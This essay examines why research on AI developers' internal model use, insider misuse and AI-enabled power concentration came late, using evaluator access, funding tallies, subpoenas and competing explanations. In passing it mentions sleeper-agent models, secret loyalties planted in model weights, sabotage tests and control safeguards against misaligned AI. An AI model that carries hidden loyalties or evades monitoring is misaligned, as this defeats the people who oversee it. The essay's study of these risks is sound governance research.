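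Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but argued that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

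Companies have a fair reason for some caution, since evaluators could be hacked or take trade secrets to a competitor they later join. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes that no sensitive information got out in either. These risks justify company laptops and secure rooms, but they less clearly justify limiting evaluators to interviews with approved employees if the interviews take place on the company's premises and the company can remove secrets before publication.

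The developers have less influence over METR through money than through the terms of access. METR does not charge companies for independent assessments like the one in July, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But both programmes are voluntary, and the White House accord that both companies signed is not legally binding. An evaluator therefore has no right to stay longer than its contract allows, and a company that dislikes the results can decline to renew the contract.

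Six people is also a small number for a company of this size. Anthropic compared its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of practice. The July investigation supports his point, since three people could not read all the material from one week of one incident.

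### Who chooses the questions

OpenAI's technical report on its own failure is the best evidence that developers now study themselves seriously. It describes the 27 June decision to let the test continue, which the outside investigators had no mandate to examine. A company that wanted only to protect its reputation would probably have left that out. OpenAI also slowed its work somewhat by withdrawing a useful model from its own staff, and both companies let in outsiders who might embarrass them.

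Yet OpenAI decided how much of that story outsiders could check. It set the dates and questions for the July investigation, and every topic it gave its four embedded assessors concerns the behaviour of models or the safeguards around them. An assessor who kept to those topics would have no reason to ask which executives can use a model with its safeguards off, or who could order a change to its training without a second approval. METR's terms at Anthropic cover the company's safety practices in general, so METR could reasonably ask both questions there.

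## How much money and how many people, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, offered up to $4 million in grants to counter AI-driven power concentration, with application review dates of 30 July and 31 October. According to the institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, it later funded 13 projects. One of the institute's aims was to learn who was working on the problem, which suggests that even an interested funder could not easily identify them.

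### The first grants

The institute planned to spend between $1 million and $4 million in total, on projects of $100,000 to $500,000 lasting up to three years. Thirteen grants at the $100,000 minimum would total $1.3 million. If the institute spent the full $4 million, the average grant was about $308,000.

The summaries of nine of the projects give an idea of how many study AI developers.

| Project | Does it study developers? |
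|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists: articles on how AI developers gain power in politics, information and the military | Yes |
| CalMatters and The Markup: investigations of who controls AI, with tools to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions | Yes |
| Institute for Security and Technology, with the Institute for Law & AI: guidance on when national security should count in antitrust decisions about AI companies | Yes, as the target of regulation |
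| Formation Research: forecasts of "lock-in", where power structures become fixed for a long time | Possibly, as one scenario |
| An index of how AI concentrates power under different types of government | No, governments |
| A review of laws and programmes on AI-enabled mass surveillance | No, mainly governments |
| Center for AI Safety: a call for research on safeguards that users cannot easily strip from openly available models | No |
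| Mila: simulations that test defences against AI manipulation of online debate | No |
| OpenMined: a system that lets owners of data keep control of it and charge for each query | No, though it could weaken developers' hold on data |

Three of the nine grants deal directly with AI companies, and at the expected size they would total between $300,000 and $1.5 million. They look at the influence companies seek in public life through lobbying, military work and market share. None of the nine summaries mentions what a company does with its unreleased models, or whether a chief executive could give one a secret loyalty.

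The topics that the institute suggested may also be part of the reason for this. Most were ways to spread power, such as publicly controlled AI, assistants loyal to their individual users and new forms of income redistribution. The suggestion closest to the conduct of developers was research on legal action against abuses of power in the AI sector. The institute was also worried about governments and about AI systems that take power themselves, so funding three projects on companies was consistent with the programme's brief.

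### A few dozen people

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, a $4 million programme that was evidently this one. It said more money was available privately.

A foundation can fund research without announcing a competition, by approaching researchers directly or employing them. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the work on *AI-Enabled Coups* while on Open Philanthropy's staff, so a tally of public grant rounds would miss most of the cost of the most detailed report on the subject.

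80,000 Hours also estimated that a few dozen people were working to reduce the risk, and that fewer did so full time. It named six organisations that had researched the problem or were interested in it: Forethought, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. Counting all their staff would greatly overstate the total, because Apollo and Redwood, for example, work mainly on misaligned AI.

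Rose Hadshar, who wrote the guide, is well placed to make this estimate because she also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*. But 80,000 Hours named organisations, not individuals, so outsiders cannot check the count. An author who wants more people to enter a field might also define it narrowly, which would lower the count.

The estimate depends heavily on who is counted. 80,000 Hours excluded the many lawyers, officials and academics who work on power concentration in general, but included people who worry mainly about presidents and generals. The number who study the leaders of AI companies must therefore be smaller than a few dozen, though the estimate doesn't show how much smaller. Caution about publicity within the field probably also keeps the number down.

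### General and dedicated calls for proposals

Much more money was available for AI governance as a whole. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* invited work in six areas of AI governance. First grants were typically worth $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. A single grant at the top of that range could be as large as the Future of Life Institute's entire programme. Open Philanthropy also offered to pass strong applications to more than 20 other philanthropists.

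The organisation later renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its *Request for Proposals* kept the same six areas until the call closed on 25 January 2026. One of them, "frontier company policy", covered practices that AI companies could adopt voluntarily or that governments could require, such as incident reporting and outside audits. The others were technical governance, government policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. None of the six was named for power concentration, internal deployment or insider misuse.

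Researchers working on any of the three risks could still have applied. A plan for reporting incidents involving unreleased models would fit under company policy, and a study of how to protect model weights from staff would fit under technical governance. Research on scenarios like Forethought's would fit under strategic analysis, which included research on possible threats. The headings show only what the funder chose to advertise, so finding out what it paid for would require judging each grant by its content.

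When Coefficient Giving closed the call, it expected to give more overall to AI governance in 2026, but wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling important gaps themselves. This could help a neglected subject, because the funder can act without waiting for anyone to apply. It also makes the funding harder for outsiders to track, since there may be no public call to count.

The first large funding call specifically about these dangers came in 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* listed twelve priority areas and offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, initially for 6 to 18 months. Applications closed on 2 July. Only the fourth area, on frontier companies' policies, is mainly about developers, but two others partly concern them.

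The fourth area included "red lines" for systems that companies supply to governments, and published specifications for models meant for government, military or internal use. A specification for internal models would help close the gap that Forethought had found in companies' public rules.

The second area covered monitoring events, such as changes in frontier companies' internal policies and in how they use AI. The third covered secret loyalties, including those planted by a small group inside an AI company. Longview's suggestions included tamper-evident fingerprints of model weights held in an independent registry, logs of training data that auditors can check, and tighter control over who can reach the weights. All three would also help against an ordinary employee who misuses their access.

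Longview Philanthropy advertised the call under power concentration but was willing to pay for some work on the other two risks. The remaining nine areas ranged from autonomous weapons and mass surveillance to building data centres in democracies. Longview thought that most of its areas already had active research communities, but that these needed to take the possibility of much more powerful AI seriously. It considered the field that connects the areas new and short of people.

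For that reason, Longview also offered funding, typically for about three months, to individuals who wanted to move into the field, such as former military officers, economists and investigative journalists. Longview presumably did not expect enough good proposals from people already in the field. If so, a shortage of researchers may have limited the field as much as a shortage of money.

It is too early to add Longview's grants to the total, because the call gave no overall budget and its page listed no awards as of 26 November 2026. Ten typical grants could cost from $1 million to $20 million a year, so grant size is a poor guide to the programme's total.

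Other calls only touch on the subject. In *II. Coordination and accountability*, for instance, Foresight Institute seeks ways for advanced AI systems to work together without giving all power to one model, laboratory or government. Only a broad count would include this call, because most of the work it invites is about cooperation between people and AI agents.

### Internal deployment and insider misuse

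Work on internal deployment seems to be much better funded than these calls suggest. METR raised $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, almost 18 times the ceiling of the Future of Life Institute's programme. Only part of that sum counts here, because METR also does a lot of other work, including research on time horizons. But even a tenth of it would be $7.1 million, which is still above the programme's ceiling.

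At least twelve people have worked on this risk, six from METR at Anthropic and six from Apollo at OpenAI. They had much better access than anyone writing about the subject in early 2025. This count excludes the researchers at IAPS and elsewhere who work on disclosure and law, and the developers' own staff who monitor internal models.

Spending on insider misuse is the hardest of the three to estimate. A developer's security department probably does much of the relevant work, such as vetting staff and restricting access to weights, and its budget would not appear in any list of research grants. That budget protects the company from theft by employees, but it is much less likely to fund a study of what the chief executive could do with a helpful-only model.

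Governments also pay for some of this work. The UK government's AI institute tests frontier models, and the EU's AI Office and the state agencies that receive developers' reports need staff to read them. A full total of spending on the risks of internal deployment would include the share of these bodies' budgets spent on models that companies have not yet released. Leaving it out makes the risks look more neglected than they are, and the error is probably largest for Europe, where the AI Office has the broadest duties.

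### How the ratio moves

This field is usually compared with research on keeping AI systems under control. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people research alignment and control, while "only tens" focus directly on stopping the use of AI to concentrate power. Control here means safeguards in case an AI system turns out to be misaligned.

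The figure of 1,000 is based on a 2025 analysis that estimated 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 non-technical ones. The note for "tens" cites a book of historical economic statistics, apparently by mistake, so readers cannot trace that number.

Suppose "a few dozen" means 36 people. The table shows how the ratio changes with this assumption and the choice of comparison group.

| People on AI-driven power concentration | Comparison group | Researchers in the comparison group for each person |
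|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1,000 in alignment and control | 28 |
| 36 | 600 technical researchers only | 17 |
| 24 | 1,100 technical and non-technical researchers | 46 |
| 60 | 600 technical researchers only | 10 |
| 12, if only a third of the 36 work full time | 1,000 in alignment and control | 83 |

The ratio therefore varies about eightfold even if everyone agrees on the basic facts. The field is still much smaller in every row, which supports the claim that few people worked on AI-driven power concentration, but 28 to 1 is a rough illustration rather than a measurement.

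For internal deployment, the comparison is nearly meaningless, because many of the 1,000 people in the comparison group may be working on the risk itself. Research on control is largely about how a company can safely use a model it does not fully trust, and one of the first places it would use such a model is inside the company. Far fewer people study how developers actually use and supervise their internal models. The field will therefore look fairly busy to someone who thinks the main problem is technical, but nearly empty to someone who thinks it is a lack of outside scrutiny.

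Comparisons of money also depend on an uncertain total. 80,000 Hours estimates that about $1 billion a year is spent on AI alignment and control, counting only grants and government money. It deliberately chose a high estimate and says the true amount could be much lower. The Future of Life Institute's $4 million would be 0.4% of that total if spent in a single year, or about 0.13% a year if spread over three years. If the true total were $200 million, these shares would be 2% and about 0.7%.

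Funding totals are larger if the subject is defined more broadly. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* describes Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years so that AI serves people and communities and not only technology platforms. In May 2026 the coalition announced its first grants, worth more than $18 million, which is over four times the size of the $4 million programme.

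Almeida (2026) adds that the MacArthur Foundation, one of the members, had already made $10 million in related grants, including $2 million for AI Now, a research institute known for criticizing the power of large technology companies. Both accounts come from a commercial website for grant applicants, so the sums need checking against the foundations' own records.

Whether this money counts depends on what one means by power concentration. Work like AI Now's concerns the market and political power that technology companies already have. Forethought and Longview worry that a small group could use AI that did not exist in 2025 to escape every check on it. Work on the first problem may well help with the second, for example by strengthening competition law. But developers' power looks like a well-funded subject if one counts all of Humanity AI's budget, and a poorly funded one if one counts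 only work on coups and secret loyalties.

### What a count of papers can and cannot show

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Of these papers, 1,178, or about 12.5%, were on safety and reliability.

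The researchers found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "risk" and "oversight". An AI model then checked the results and sorted the papers into eight categories. For most of the analysis, the researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI got credit for half a paper and half its citations.

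After this adjustment, safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies were not avoiding safety research in general. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

The companies studied a narrower range of topics. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluating models, while policy and governance stayed a low priority. They also searched for papers on eight risks and settings that matter once a product is in use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Such papers made up about 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. After the adjustment for authorship, only six of the companies' papers dealt with behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery.

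This is good evidence that developers published little about some of the harms their products might cause, but only indirect evidence about harms that begin inside a company, because neither the categories nor the keyword searches separate out internal deployment, insider misuse or developers' power. For example, a classifier would probably have filed Anthropic's sabotage tests of October 2024 under testing or alignment, along with hundreds of papers on other subjects.

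The division into research before and after deployment also fits internal deployment badly. Strauss and colleagues use "deployment" for commercial use by customers, and they want more research on what happens after it begins. METR's complaint in January 2025 was about the period before release, when staff may already be using the model. Strauss and colleagues would classify a paper on that period as pre-deployment research, which they consider relatively well covered. Their results could therefore make internal deployment look better studied than it was.

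The sample would have missed most of the relevant work in any case. It ended in March 2025, a month before Apollo and Forethought published their reports, and it covered only companies and universities. METR, Apollo, IAPS and Forethought are neither, so their publications would have counted only if a co-author worked at one of the eleven institutions. An earlier survey by Oscar Delaney and colleagues, some of whose data Strauss and colleagues reused, covered only technical safety research before deployment.

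A more useful count would include think tanks and law journals, continue through 2026, and sort each paper by who causes the harm: a customer, the model, an employee or the company's leaders. Two people should classify a sample independently, because a paper on monitoring internal models could fit more than one group. The count should also record the year when steady work on each subject began. If work on customers who use AI to make weapons began years before work on executives who misuse it, the delay would need an explanation.

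## Why the work came late: the explanations compared

At least five explanations could account for the delay. The danger may have seemed remote until models could do AI research. The evidence may have been on the companies' own servers, where outsiders could not see it. Funders, evaluators and researchers may have depended on developers for money, access or jobs. Some people may have held back because they feared retaliation or a political fight, or did not want to give ambitious leaders ideas. Researchers may have worried so much about misaligned AI that they took developers' good intentions for granted.

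Several of these could be true at once, but each would leave different traces in the record.

| Explanation | Who would move first | When | With what kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remoteness | Forecasters inside and outside the companies, at about the same time | When models begin to speed up AI research | Scenarios about future systems |
| Secrecy | Developers' staff and outsiders with access | When companies open up | Measurements of internal use, with no delay to work on coups |
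| Dependence | People without ties to developers | When independent money appears | Criticism from outsiders, and safer topics from everyone else |
| Fear | People with secure jobs or legal protection | When speaking becomes safer | Anonymous, softened or postponed work |
| Framing | People who already study misaligned AI | When someone widens the question | Work on rogue models first, and on employees and executives later |

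### A remote danger

The remoteness explanation fits the timing fairly well. METR, Apollo and Forethought all published between January and April 2025, when leaders of AI companies were predicting human-level AI within a decade. Apollo's and Forethought's scenarios both depend on automated AI research. Someone studying internal deployment in 2020 would mostly have found engineers trying out models that could do very little on their own.

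But AI safety researchers had spent years on dangers that were just as remote. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, says in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that about ten years ago, when AI safety seemed "a lot weirder", his organisation thought a disaster was unlikely but the stakes were high enough to justify its attention. The same reasoning would have justified a study of AI-enabled coups.

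Some of the groundwork for such a study already existed. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then known, in 2019 and later led a team that investigated the beliefs behind its AI work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" as a summary of the team's hypotheses. Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, wrote one of the team's reports, on how AI might cause explosive economic growth. He had therefore worked on one of the main premises of the coup argument well before applying it to coups.

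A reasonable explanation for this order is that a leader can use AI to stage a coup only if it obeys, so researchers who expected advanced AI to be uncontrollable had little reason to ask who would control it. Human misuse became a more pressing concern as developers got better at making models follow instructions.

The explanation that the risks seemed remote is least convincing for minor insider misuse. Changing a chatbot's instructions to favour a politician doesn't require a model that can do AI research. It was possible as soon as chatbots had large audiences, about two years before someone did it to Grok.

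### Records that outsiders could not see

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) found that most third-party evaluations had not included access to developers' live internal systems. When evaluators can't see how a company uses its own model, it is hard for them to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. Developers also do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or slightly more than two per card.

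Even evaluators with good contacts at the companies had no right to this access. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI informal and said it did not yet have formal access commitments. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described evaluators as relying on "company goodwill", with only a few developers taking part.

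Evaluators also keep some of what they learn confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Apollo Research wants everyone in a collaboration with a developer to sign a non-disclosure agreement and treats every new project as secret by default. Some relevant work may therefore have been done before 2025 but never made public.

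Secrecy explains the lack of measurements, but not why the arguments came late. In 2026, when four companies let METR study their internal models, METR produced the kind of evidence that its 2025 post had lacked. But the 2025 post needed almost no private information. Anyone could have made the same argument in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 after months of internal use. Writing about coups didn't require internal records either.

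Secrecy also overlaps with dependence, because evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to avoid the most awkward questions.

### Donors, contracts and careers

Several important donors to AI safety have also invested in Anthropic. Most of the money that Coefficient Giving has given away came from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, donate through Good Ventures, a foundation that has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. A news article carried by Newsio reports that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021.

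According to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic the same year and is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. Sam Bankman-Fried, another donor to work on AI risk, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which invested $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing. According to Fortune (2025), the stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

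Much more money from Anthropic may follow. All seven of its co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites an estimate that each owns about 1.8% of the company. At the valuation of February 2026, each pledge would be worth

0.8 × 0.018 × $380 billion ≈ $5.5 billion,

or about $38 billion for all seven. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has written that its employees "could be a major source of donations" to the kind of nonprofit that might review the company. Transformer itself is part of this network, since Coefficient is its main funder.

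Karnofsky's career shows how people move between these institutions. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Carlsmith followed him from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. He planned to accept shares in the company, although he acknowledged that employees who put safety before commercial success could lose a lot of money. His reasons included the good he could do with donations and his own security and freedom, and he said that he might give up the shares later.

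People who have publicly criticised a developer can still find work at another. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn*, now work at Anthropic, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

METR and Apollo have very different rules about payment. METR takes no money from developers and refuses donations from their employees. But Barnes points out in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR still competes with those developers for staff.

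Apollo, by contrast, generally asks developers to pay a fair market price for its work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, and any other grant or investment from a company Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not take part in evaluating it. Apollo started with help from an Open Philanthropy grant (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a company with private investors and would build tools for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It gave a board seat to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

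### The funders' reply and the test of dependence

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". When Smith mentioned the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it was "definitely not". He also argued that philanthropy should pay for safety work partly because companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

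Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who recommend grants to update a list of their close relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The legal team may then recommend an independent reviewer or tell the person to withdraw. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The published summary contains no equivalent rules for the donors whose money the staff distribute. Coefficient acknowledged a related problem in October 2025, when it wrote that it provided too large a share of AI safety funding and asked other funders to help correct its blind spots.

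The first reports came from researchers who had these ties, which does not fit the simple explanation that the ties kept people away from the subject. METR relied on the developers' goodwill when it criticised their approach to testing. Apollo Research says that it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025, the year it published *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, paid for much of the work on *AI-Enabled Coups*.

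A financial tie can also make a watchdog harsher towards a competitor. Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, and the following summer Redwood helped investigate OpenAI's agents. The record contains no evidence that Coefficient's links to Anthropic influenced Redwood, but if they did, they could have made it less lenient towards OpenAI.

A subtler kind of dependence is harder to rule out. Evaluators can sell developers a way to monitor rogue models, but a chief executive is unlikely to pay for safeguards against their own actions. Commercial ties could therefore encourage work on internal deployment while discouraging work on the risks from leaders, and most evaluators have concentrated on models. But Apollo devoted one of its two scenarios to a company gaining unchecked power, nine months before it announced its product team. The only evidence for this kind of dependence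 is a correlation between who pays and what gets studied. No public document shows a funder or developer stopping a study of any of the three risks.

### The subpoenas of 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or testimony, to several nonprofits that had criticised it. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode, one of the sponsors of California's SB 53, received two early that month, one addressed to the organisation and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) reports that on 19 August someone came to serve papers at the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. NBC News counted seven such nonprofits, according to the TechCrunch article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety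 advocates*.

Calvin gave his account after SB 53 became law, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces it. A sheriff's deputy came to his door with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. The company demanded, among other things, all his private communications about SB 53. Calvin publicly accused it of intimidation. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover his organisation after seeing news coverage of OpenAI's subpoenas.

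Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were a normal part of defending the company against Elon Musk's lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and other groups had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, so OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Kwon also called using a sheriff standard procedure and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only asked for it to be consistent with other rules. Johnston says The Midas Project has never spoken to Musk or taken money from him.

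Kwon's explanation fits the questions about funding better than it fits the demand for everything Calvin had written privately about a state bill. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so the breadth of the demand does not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, but it could still have frightened people. Many of the nonprofit leaders TechCrunch contacted would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their groups.

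The subpoenas cannot explain why research was scarce before 2025, because they came months after METR, Apollo and Forethought had published. They may have discouraged later work on power concentration. Encode and The Midas Project had both scrutinised OpenAI's restructuring and who would control the company, which is closer to the subject of power concentration than Gebru's and Toner's papers were.

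### Who says they held back?

Calvin has given the clearest first-hand account of waiting. He wrote that he had kept quiet about the subpoena because he "didn't want to distract from SB 53". His silence was a tactical decision about publicity and lasted about two months, and he worked on the bill throughout. The researchers behind the early 2025 reports have not publicly given a comparable reason for starting when they did.

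Their caution is easier to see in how they present the subject. Davidson worries that talk of coups sounds accusatory, and 80,000 Hours worries about giving people ideas. Such concerns could lead writers to soften their language or leave work unpublished. They might also have kept some people from writing about the subject at all, but there is no record of how many.

Surveys could help, but there are few. The policy paper *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* reports that employees fear retaliation, citing anonymous surveys that it doesn't name. AIWI invited staff at six companies to take an anonymous survey about how their employers manage risk, and promised to publish a report. It has also collected cases of insiders who raised concerns, and counts 6 who gave their names and 16 who did not. This suggests that insiders consider it risky to be named, but the count leaves out everyone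 who stayed silent.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) calls self-censorship by employees a significant limitation of outside reviews. But even a good survey of employees would not show whether academics or think-tank researchers avoid certain topics. Finding that out would require asking those researchers which projects they had considered and dropped, and why.

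The companies' record on protecting such people is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws that include whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. But both have dropped non-disparagement clauses from their standard agreements. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, published his criticism of unmonitored internal use in April 2025, about a year after OpenAI began to drop its clauses. That timing is consistent with fear having held people back, but researchers with no such agreements also began to publish in April 2025.

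### Good intentions as an assumption

METR and other safety organisations developed around the problem of controlling AI. METR describes its mission in terms of whether developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It says that most people do not want this, but that it could happen anyway because decision-makers fail to see the danger or to coordinate. In this account, developers may be careless or under pressure, but they have no malicious plans.

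Safety researchers had reasons to think well of AI developers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that the founders of the three leading companies all said reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motivation. Many safety researchers also knew people who worked at these companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the AI safety movement's traditional approach as an "inside game", with many of its members working at developers or in government.

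Davidson's interview with AXRP gives two examples of how this assumption shaped technical research. Anthropic had built its sleeper-agent models to study misalignment, so it did not design them to imitate a loyalty that one person hides from colleagues. Computer security specialists were mainly trying to stop thieves from copying model weights, but planting a secret loyalty involves changing the weights, which calls for different protections. Davidson thought a plan for preventing unauthorised changes would be fairly easy to start on. Cost and secrecy are poor explanations for leaving such work undone, and it is hard to see why a security team would fear retaliation for doing it.

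The order of the work also fits this explanation. Anthropic tested models for sabotage in 2024, METR and Apollo wrote mostly about misaligned models in early 2025, and only Forethought made human plotters its main subject. In 2026 OpenAI's embedded evaluators were still studying model behaviour, though OpenAI had agreed to those topics and had its own reasons to prefer them.

Framing and dependence are hard to separate because people can absorb assumptions from their friends and employers. Transformer notes that many people at organisations that monitor Anthropic share a worldview with its employees. In a reply to Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee doubted that owning shares affected their judgement much, and thought their social environment, their secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being in the know were stronger influences. Another commenter replied that people are not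 always aware of what influences them.

Funders can also spread assumptions. The Politico report *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described more than a dozen fellows paid by Open Philanthropy who worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It suggested that their focus on AI catastrophe might crowd out other worries and benefit AI companies. The theory of undone science covers this kind of influence too.

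### Why small numbers are weak evidence

New subjects usually have few researchers, whether or not the work threatens anyone. Davidson told AXRP that Forethought also wanted to study how people will divide up resources in space, how AI could improve government decisions, and whether to pay misaligned AIs to cooperate. He called the last "still underexplored". Studying these subjects doesn't involve accusing an AI company of anything, and the use of resources in space has hardly any bearing on a developer's business today. Davidson also said that newcomers had no good route into this kind of research, which would keep numbers low across all of Forethought's subjects.

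A rough calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 30% chance that researchers avoided a new subject because it was inconvenient to developers. A subject that people avoid has a 95% chance of having few researchers, and any other new subject has an 80% chance. On learning that there are few researchers, this person should raise the probability of avoidance to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 34%.

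The inputs are invented, but the increase will be small whenever most new subjects have few researchers anyway. A shortage that lasts ten years would be much stronger evidence, because harmless subjects should have attracted more people by then.

### The verdict for each risk

For internal deployment, secrecy and remoteness together explain most of the delay. Outsiders' lack of access is directly documented, and they produced measurements soon after they got access. Remoteness can explain why nobody made METR's argument in 2023, when a model like GPT-4 could do little damage inside a company. This explanation is inferred from timing, since no one has said they considered the argument then and set it aside. Dependence is the least convincing explanation here, because evaluators with close ties to developers published first.

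The pattern is different for insider misuse. By 2024, security researchers had studied thieves in detail, but they had paid much less attention to authorised users and hardly any to executives. The framing explanation fits this well, since even RAND and the European Union focused on thieves, although that evidence is only a correlation. Secrecy probably contributed, since only the companies could see what their staff asked the models to do. Fear may have kept some employees quiet, but the evidence is testimony from people who eventually spoke and surveys that nobody has identified.

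Secrecy explains almost none of the delay in research on power concentration, and remoteness does not explain why that research began so long after research on misaligned AI. Davidson's remark about how few people had studied planted loyalties is testimony in support of the framing explanation. The evidence for avoidance is mainly the absence of early work, which could have several causes.

The timing of research on heads of state is evidence against avoidance as the main cause. If researchers had avoided the subject to protect AI companies, they could still have worked out how a president or a general could use AI to seize power. But Forethought's detailed account of how a president might carry out an AI-enabled coup appeared only in April 2025, in the same report as its account of how a chief executive might. General concern about heads of state came somewhat earlier, since Dafoe raised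 the danger of AI-assisted totalitarianism in 2018, mainly with governments in mind.
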